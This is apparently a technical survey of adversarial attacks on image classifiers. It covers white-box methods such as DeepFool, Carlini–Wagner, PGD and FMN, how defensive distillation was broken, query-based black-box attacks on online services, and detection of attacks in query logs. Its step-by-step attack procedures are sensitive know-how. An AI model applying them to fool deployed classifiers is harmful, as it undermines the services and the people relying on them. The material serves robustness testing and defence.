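The boundary of a neural network is curved, so DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point in place of w. It jumps to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, computes a new gradient there, and jumps again. This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Suppose the only input is x, which starts at 2, and the score is x² − 2. The score is 2 and the slope is 4, so the first jump goes to 1.5. The score there is 0.25 and the slope is 3, so the second jump goes to about 1.417. The boundary is at about 1.414. These jumps get closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, which moves x to about 1.405, on the other side.

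With more than two classes, each iteration has to choose which boundary to aim for:

1. Compute the score of every class and the gradient of every score.
2. For each rival class, take the amount by which its score trails the current class, and divide it by the length of the difference between the two gradients. The result estimates the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Jump to the nearest boundary.
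4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

A class that trails by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 4 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by only 1 point with a gradient difference of length 1 is twice as far.

One iteration of DeepFool on a ten-class network takes one forward pass and ten backward passes. On ImageNet it would take a thousand backward passes, so implementations let the user limit the search to fewer classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists this limit as one of DeepFool's settings and notes that DeepFool cannot target a label the attacker has chosen.

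Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM and more than 50 for the L-BFGS attack. Its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, about the same as L-BFGS's 2.4% and about a fifth of FGSM's 12%. This comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When the researchers measured both attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, FGSM's perturbations were only three times as large as DeepFool's.

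DeepFool is greedy, and its designers acknowledged that it may miss the smallest perturbation. For example, if the score is 1 − x₂ − x₁² and the image is at (0, 0), the gradient points straight along x₂, so DeepFool jumps to the boundary at (0, 1) and stops, having moved a distance of 1. But the boundary bends towards the image on both sides, and the boundary point (0.71, 0.5) is only 0.87 away. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found much larger gaps on real networks. Their adversarial examples had an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and 0.32 on an ImageNet network, compared with 0.91.

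### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and tested alternatives for each of its parts. Their ℓ2 attack is targeted, and it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of the target class, −κ)

With κ at zero, g is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest other score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is κ above the highest other score.

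The attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by a change of variables:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The S-shaped function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can give w any value and still get a valid image. Clipping inside the loss would also give valid images, but once a pixel went past its limit, its gradient would be zero and gradient descent could not bring it back.

The constant c sets how much the attack cares about the label compared with the distance. Suppose that the target trails by 3 points and that each unit of change δ in a single input closes the gap by 2. The attack then minimises δ² + c(3 − 2δ) until the gap is closed. With c = 1 the minimum is at δ = 1, where the target still trails by a point and the attack has failed. With c = 1.5 the minimum is at δ = 1.5, where the scores are level. On a real network a very large c also does harm, because the first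 steps rush in whichever direction lowers g fastest and end at an unnecessarily distant example. The right value differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it:

1. Choose a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum over w with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. If the image now has the target label, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
4. Repeat, and keep the closest successful image.
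5. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels. If rounding spoils the attack, adjust pixels one at a time until it works again.

To compare different losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, for completeness. That is 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes for one image and one target. Adam got within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The search can still settle in a poor local minimum. They recommended reducing this risk by using several random starting points, which multiplies the number of passes again.

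The comparison covered seven choices for g on 1,000 MNIST cases. With cross-entropy, which most earlier attacks used, the attack always succeeded, but its perturbations averaged 4.35 in length. With the difference between logits, the average was 3.47. Three losses computed from the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner explained the difference by tracking the scores along the line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability stays near zero for most of the way, then rises sharply. For one loss built on the softmax output, they measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. With this loss, a value of c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end. The slope of the logit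 difference changes much less, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

They also built versions for two other norms. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. The ℓ∞ version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success. It can't penalise the ℓ∞ norm directly because that norm depends only on the largest change, so the optimiser would reduce the change to one pixel while the change to another grew. The table gives the average perturbation size for randomly chosen targets, with success rates in brackets. The saliency-map attack, an earlier ℓ0 method, repeatedly changes the pair of pixels that does most to raise the target class's score.

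| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| Saliency map | ℓ0 | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | – (0%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0 | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks have a large advantage over earlier attacks for ℓ0 and a smaller one for ℓ∞. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method came close to the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ results in about a tenth of the time, so most of the improvement over FGSM there came from taking more than one step. The saliency-map attack has a success rate of zero on ImageNet because searching all pairs of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step, which Carlini and Wagner considered too much computation and counted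 as a failure.

### Breaking defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used the attack to test defensive distillation, which at the time looked like one of the most successful defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it stopped nearly all saliency-map attacks. The defender follows these steps:

1. Train a network whose softmax divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before it converts them to probabilities.
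2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and put it into use.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported a similar result for FGSM. The table lists these success rates alongside those of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack.

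| Attack | Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, at most 112 values changed | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Saliency map, at most 112 values changed | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 88.03% | under 1.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

The earlier attacks failed because of rounding. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to offset the division. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the large logits go into the softmax undivided. If the correct class's logit leads by 5 in an ordinary network, the runner-up's probability is about 0.7% of the leader's. In the distilled network, the lead is about 500 and the ratio is roughly 10⁻²¹⁷. This is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The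 gradient of the loss then becomes zero too, and an attack that follows it can't change the input. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses the logits themselves, whose gradients are still useful.

The first attack to break defensive distillation had been simpler. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by dividing the logits to shrink them before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced its target label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

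Distillation did move adversarial examples somewhat further from the original inputs, raising the average ℓ2 distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this almost worthless, which is a little harsh given the 80% increase on CIFAR-10, though 0.60 is still a small perturbation. Raising the temperature did not improve robustness. When they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the saliency-map attack succeeded much less often at higher temperatures, but the distance to the nearest adversarial examples they could find was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

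They then broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with κ at 40, so that the wrong class led by a wide margin, and gave the resulting images to the distilled network. Nearly all of them fooled it too. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for nearly all images to transfer. Testers can use this method to check a defence that destroys gradients, which researchers call gradient masking.

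### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the fixed-budget problem. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), has the same update as the basic iterative method, but it starts at random and can start again:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every input by α in the direction of its sign.
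3. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point within the budget.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from a new random point if the network still gives the correct label and there is compute left.

In a simple example, an image has two inputs, both at 0.5, and the attack has a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.04. The loss rises with the first input and falls with the second, so the gradient's signs are always (+, −). The attack starts at the original image to keep the arithmetic short.

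| Step | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) |

The third move goes 0.02 too far in both inputs, and the projection brings the perturbation back to the corner of the permitted square. Further steps leave it there unless a sign changes. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the projection would instead shorten the whole perturbation, and it would be needed one move earlier. After the second move the perturbation would be (0.08, −0.08), which has length about 0.113, and the projection would scale it down to about (0.07, −0.07).

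A random start can increase the number of steps an attack needs. From (0.43, 0.58), three steps reach only (0.55, 0.46). To guarantee reaching any corner from any start, the number of steps times the step size must be at least twice the budget, which here means five steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but crossing the full range takes 0.6, so some pixels could not move from one end of the range to the other.

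The number of gradient passes PGD needs is the number of steps multiplied by the number of starts. The table shows the results of extra passes on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples.

| Steps | Starts | Passes of each kind per image, at most | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

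Fifty times as much computation lowered the measured accuracy by about 4 points. Single-step FGSM had left it at 95.6%. On the CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Thirty steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss left it at 46.8%. The choice of loss therefore mattered less on a network with usable gradients than it had on a distilled one.

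### Do all the random starts lead to the same height?

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, and a gradient attack can get stuck on any of them. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For any one image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, although the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

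The runs ended at different maxima. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss fell and then rose again along a straight line between two of them. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so an attacker who reaches any one of them has done about as well as this method allows.

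From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss, as every white-box attack in this section does. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other first-order attack.

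The experiment shows only that restarting PGD rarely finds a much higher loss on those networks. All 100,000 runs followed the same rule, so a weakness in the rule would have affected all of them and produced no outliers. On a distilled network whose gradient is zero everywhere, for example, every run would stay where it started, and the final losses would cluster tightly near zero. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

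Two perturbed images with nearly equal losses can also lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. In the table above, an attack with 20 starts of 40 steps each fooled the MNIST network on 2.8% more of the images than a single start did. That difference matters to a tester, who counts errors, even if the average loss hardly changes.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best attacks known by then had lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network from a claimed 89.6% to 88.0%, and that of the CIFAR-10 network from 44.7% to 44.0%. PGD had therefore come within two points of the best known attacks on the networks that the conjecture was about. For another CIFAR-10 network, the drop was 3 points, from 62.5% to 59.5%. But PGD can also be badly wrong, as shown by the gap of more than 22 points on a classifier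 of handwritten digits, mentioned earlier. A tester can't tell from the agreement between restarts whether PGD's result is close or badly wrong.

### Cheaper ways to find the smallest perturbation

PGD did not improve on Carlini and Wagner's approach to the minimum-norm problem, which required a separate search for c on every image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) plotted the values of c that this search found for MNIST digits. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value would work for every image.

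Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere of radius ε around the image and changes the radius as it goes:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the image before this step already fooled the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it didn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. Stretch or shorten the perturbation so that its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.
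4. Repeat, and keep the shortest perturbation that worked.

For example, with γ = 0.05 and a radius of 1, a failure raises the radius to 1.05 and a success then lowers it to 0.9975. When the attack crosses the boundary at every step, each pair of steps shrinks the radius by 0.25%, which gives a fine search without extra computation. The gradient of cross-entropy can be tiny at the original image and grow by orders of magnitude along the way, so DDN uses only the gradient's direction and takes steps of a fixed length.

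Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours. Their perturbations were also smaller on average. On the other datasets, their attack found perturbations of about the same size with about a hundredth of the iterations. However, it works only for the ℓ2 norm.

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). Stretching a perturbation to a fixed length works badly when only a few pixels may change, so FMN shortens perturbations that exceed ε and leaves shorter ones alone. Under ℓ0 it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. It follows the difference between logits, G, instead of cross-entropy. Until it has found a first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary in much the same way as DeepFool:

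ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + G / ‖∇G‖_q

Here q is 2 for an ℓ2 attack, 1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ∞ for an ℓ1 attack. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points and the gradient of the lead is (3, 4). The boundary is then about 2/5 = 0.4 away in the ℓ2 norm, 2/7 ≈ 0.29 in ℓ∞ and 2/4 = 0.5 in ℓ1. After the first success, FMN raises and lowers ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but shrinks the percentage over the run so that the attack converges.

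FMN takes less computation per step than some rival attacks, which have to solve a small optimisation problem each time. It needs one gradient per step and can start from the original image, while one of those rivals has to start from an image that the network already misclassifies. Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 test images, with at least 1,000 forward passes per run, and reported smaller perturbations and faster convergence for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ2 they claimed only to match existing attacks, so a tester who cares about ℓ2 gains little over DDN. In one of their two set-ups they also ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result, so a tester who wants those figures has to do all the runs.

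FMN can still stop at a local optimum, and it needs enough steps and a small enough final step size. Its designers described it as robust to the choice of settings, but *HO-FMN* (2024) introduced a method for tuning them. HO-FMN also starts with no limit on the perturbation, so that the first steps can explore freely.

DeepFool remained attractive because it was fast, even though its perturbations were five times too long on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) argued that the ℓ2 attacks available by then either took a lot of computation or were inaccurate. They generalised DeepFool into a family of attacks that trade computation against accuracy, and recommended them for testing large models. Like DeepFool and DDN, these attacks are built for ℓ2, so a tester with an ℓ0 threat model needs a different attack.

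The ℓ0 norm is awkward for gradient methods because it counts changed entries. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the count as it was, so the slope is zero. Carlini and Wagner got around this by freezing pixels one after another, which means running an ℓ2 attack many times. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth formula that an optimiser can follow directly:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

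With σ = 0.001, an unchanged entry contributes 0, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 1 contributes 0.999. The slope is about 16 at a change of 0.01 and only 0.002 at a change of 1, so the optimiser pushes small changes to zero and leaves large ones alone. The attack minimises the loss until the network is wrong, then reduces this approximate count, and returns to the loss if the network becomes correct again. This avoids the repeated ℓ2 runs, but the count is no longer exact. A hundred leftover changes of 0.01 add only about 9 to the formula, although they add 100 to the true ℓ0 norm.

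## 2016–2020: Attacks without access to gradients

An attacker who can only send images to an online service can't run a backward pass through its model. His options depend on his access, which is also how Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) classify attackers in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. If he has data similar to the model's training data, he can train his own model and attack that. If the service returns a score for every class, he can estimate the gradient. If it returns only labels, he can search for where the label changes.

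### Attacking a substitute

The first route relies on transferability, which Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, like the substitute PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues trained, and sends the results to the real target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that he can train the surrogate with very little data, using the target to label it:

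1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each input.
3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
4. For each input, compute the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label. Move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign and add the result to the collection as a new input.
5. Repeat from the second step several times, then attack the surrogate with FGSM.

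The fourth step places new queries where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because another label is most informative there. When the researchers used random noise to choose the queries, the surrogate failed to learn.

The set doubles in each round, so 100 drawings become 6,400 inputs after six rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can generate new inputs from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. If he doubles the set three times and then adds 400 inputs in each of three more rounds, he needs 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries. He makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images.

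Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. A surrogate built up from 100 hand-drawn digits got only 67% of test digits right, but 78.72% of the FGSM images made with it fooled MetaMind's model. Starting from 150 real test digits raised this to 84.24%. The same approach fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of images. The MetaMind attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range, on a very easy task, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The researchers also concluded that the surrogate's architecture had a limited effect, but their data suggest a larger one. In one comparison the success rate ranged from 43% to 76%, and it was highest when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

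### Several surrogates at once

Training a surrogate from queries is hard to scale to ImageNet, but an attacker can download networks already trained on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested attacks across five such networks, using 100 photographs, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Untargeted examples made on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples almost always worked on the network they were made for, but at most 4% of them produced the chosen label on a different one.

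They then attacked four networks together and tested the result on the fifth. If pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, the attack solves

minimise −log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λ·d(x, x′)

where the weights α add up to one and d is the distance from the original image. In practice they set λ to zero and controlled the size of the perturbation through the step length. The chosen label now transferred to the fifth network in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on the network. Untargeted examples fooled it at least 94% of the time, with smaller perturbations than the single-network attack had used. The targeted perturbations were larger than before, but enlarging the single-network ones hadn't helped, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

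An ensemble helps because much of the perturbation an attack finds on one network is specific to that network. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were close to 90 degrees apart, so a small step that raises one network's loss barely changes another's. Attacking several networks together favours changes that work on all of them. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, compared perturbations with a map of how sharply each pixel differs from its neighbours. Perturbations from a single network were almost unrelated to the map, but the average over ten networks had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with it, so the shared part of the attack tends to blur fine detail.

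Targeted transfer is harder because networks agree less about the wrong labels than about the correct one. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that different networks assigned across a flat slice of the space around one photograph. The boundaries of the correctly labeled region nearly coincided across networks, but beyond them the networks disagreed about the label. No slice contained more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which also helps to explain why one-step attacks rarely produce a chosen label.

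Success rates for transfer attacks still vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. In Liang and Pun's tests, recent targeted transfer attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, and 4.1% if the defender had sharpened the images before the attacker got them. Against adversarially trained networks, transfer attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time on average without sharpening and 10.3% with it. The 10.7% doesn't mean that targeted transfer has got worse since 2016, because Liu and colleagues used larger perturbations. Their targeted perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 30 brightness levels, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows at most 8.

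### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see scores doesn't need a surrogate. He can estimate the slope of the loss for one input value by moving that value up and down by a small amount h and comparing the results. If g is the slope and c the curvature, then

L(x + h) ≈ L(x) + hg + ½h²c

L(x − h) ≈ L(x) − hg + ½h²c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both L(x) and the curvature, which leaves

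g ≈ (L(x + h) − L(x − h)) / 2h

The function x³ has a slope of 3 at x = 1. Taking a step of 0.1 in each direction gives an estimate of (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, while a forward step alone gives 3.31.

Each input value takes two queries. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, reduced this number for the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack uses logits, which a service normally hides, but the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker can recover what he needs from the output. ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation) saves queries in three ways:

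- It estimates the slopes of 128 randomly chosen values and updates those straight away, which takes 256 queries per step.
- It searches for a small perturbation, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 values to search. If that isn't enough, it moves on to a finer grid.
- On the finer grids, it samples more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot, usually near the main object.

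Chen and colleagues limited ZOO to 1,500 steps per image against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values. Those steps took 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 needed for one complete gradient. The untargeted attack fooled the network on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as long as those of the white-box attack. A targeted attack needed far more queries. Getting the network to label one difficult picture of a bagel "grand piano" took 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries, and the attack failed without the gradual move to finer grids. On CIFAR-10, where queries are less of an obstacle, ZOO reached its target label 96.8% of the time, compared with at most 11.5% for attacks through a trained surrogate.

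Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which move all the values at once in random directions. For each random direction u, the attacker queries the image with σu added and with σu subtracted. If F is the probability of the target label, the estimate from n pairs is

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) uᵢ

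Each term is the slope along one direction multiplied by that direction. Suppose the true gradient with respect to two inputs is (3, 1). The slope along (1, 1) is 4, so that term is (4, 4). The slope along (1, −1) is 2, so that term is (2, −2). The average of the two terms is (3, 1), which is the true gradient.

The estimate is very rough when there are few directions and many inputs. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, per gradient. In an image of 150,528 values, 25 random directions capture about 1.3% of the gradient's length. The attack still works because the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. They used these estimates in PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and made Inception-v3 output the chosen label for 99.2% of images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, enough for 231 gradient estimates.

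They also attacked a service that returns only the top label and its probability. Such a service doesn't return the target label for the original image, so the attack starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually changes it to resemble the original, keeping the target label on top. This worked for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

Both methods rely on input changes so small that a real service may erase them. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ZOO changes a value by 0.0001, and NES adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image. Rounding the image to 8 bits would erase about 95% of the NES noise and all of ZOO's change. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files therefore needs larger test steps, which make the estimated slopes less accurate.

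### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up estimating gradients and used random search. The attack lowers the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), over all classes k other than y

This is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong one, and a negative value means that the attack has succeeded. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

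1. Start with a perturbation that already uses the full budget.
2. Choose the side of a square. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.
3. Put the square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε.
4. Query the model with the new image.
5. Keep the square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

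If the correct class scores 0.62 and the runner-up 0.30, the margin is 0.32. If adding a square changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.34, the margin falls to 0.21, so the attack keeps the square. Every attempt takes one query, whether it succeeds or not.

The attack tries only changes of the maximum allowed size because, as the derivation of FGSM showed, the best ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear score changes every value by that amount. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) links the squares to convolutional filters, which process neighbouring pixels together. Scattered changes tend to cancel out within a filter, unlike the changes in a uniform patch.

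On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues' untargeted attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. Its advantage was smaller for targeted attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) allow the attack 5,000 queries per image when they test defences. Estimating one finite-difference gradient on an image of 150,528 values takes about 60 times as many queries.

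### When the model returns only a label

If the service returns only a label, most small changes to an image don't change the output. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding random noise to the image 50 times and measuring how often the service still returned the target label. They then used NES to estimate the gradient of this score. Each estimate needed 50 scores, and each score needed 50 queries, so each step took 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median number of queries was 2.7 million.

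The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge developed at about the same time, uses single labels more directly. It begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a photograph of another object, and brings it closer to the original:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original about the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
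4. Adjust the step sizes so that a reasonable share of attempts succeeds, then repeat.

The image ends up moving along the decision boundary, just on the wrong side. The attack needs many queries because each one returns only a yes or no. If every successful attempt shortens the distance by 0.1%, reducing it to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 4,600 successes, or about 9,200 queries if half of the attempts fail. Progress usually slows near the end, so real runs take longer.

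HopSkipJump, published in 2019, estimates the direction in which the boundary faces. It first uses a binary search to find the boundary on the line between a misclassified image and the original. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then adds small random perturbations to the boundary point and queries the model for the label of each result. It adds the perturbations that gave a wrong label, subtracts those that gave the correct one, and divides by the number of perturbations. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a wrong label, while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the correct one, the result is (1, 0), which points straight into the misclassified region. The attack jumps in that direction, searches back towards the original for the boundary, and repeats the process from this closer point.

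The test points must be close to the decision boundary, because elsewhere they would all have the same label. A common setting uses 100 test points in the first round and 100 times the square root of the round number in later rounds. Ten rounds then take about 2,200 queries and thirty take about 11,200, plus those used for the binary searches. A tester can stop at any point and still have an adversarial example, but its perturbation may exceed the allowed budget.

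### Comparing the routes

The success rates in the table come from different models, budgets and goals, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Route | What the attacker sees | Queries to the target | Success | What the defender could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public surrogates | Nothing until the final attempt | None while searching | 10.7% on average for recent targeted attacks | Only the finished image |
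| Trained surrogate | Labels | 6,400, once for all images | 78.72% on digits, untargeted | Many odd synthetic inputs |
| ZOO | Probabilities of all classes | 384,000 per image | 88.9% on ImageNet, untargeted | Huge numbers of nearly identical images |
| NES | Probability of the target label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% on ImageNet, targeted | Bursts of nearly identical images |
| Square Attack | Scores of all classes | Up to 5,000 in the standard test | Varies widely with the defence | Images that differ by one square |
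| NES with labels | Top label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% on ImageNet, targeted | Millions of nearly identical images |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Top label | Thousands or more | Depends on the distance allowed | Labels that keep flipping between similar images |

Hiding a model's scores makes an attack more expensive but does not remove the adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the median NES attack would cost about $28 with scores and $6,500 with labels alone.

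### Checking a white-box result

A tester with full access to a model should still run an attack that ignores the gradient. If this attack finds more adversarial examples than the gradient attack under the same budget, the gradient attack has missed some.

Croce and Hein found several defences that appeared robust under some gradient attacks but were much weaker under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. One CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under a gradient attack that used cross-entropy, but 35.82% under Square Attack. Another gradient attack with a different loss reduced it to zero. On a second defence, a white-box minimum-norm attack found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. This is why Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, now a standard robustness test.

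Square Attack can show that a network is vulnerable, but its failure doesn't show that the network is robust. On a third network, it left an accuracy of 71.43%, while a gradient attack left 0.53%. Random search can also stall if the output probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, as they did in the distilled networks, so a tester should use the logits.

### Spotting an attack in the query log

Papernot and colleagues warned that an attacker who sends too many queries becomes easy to detect. Similarity between the queries can also expose the attack. The 50 test images in one NES step differ by less than a brightness level in almost every pixel. Two successive Square Attack queries differ only inside one square, and a square with 32-pixel sides covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. A defender can store a coarse fingerprint of each recent image, such as a tiny version with rounded brightness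 values, and raise an alarm when too many match. Such a detector is called stateful because it remembers earlier queries.

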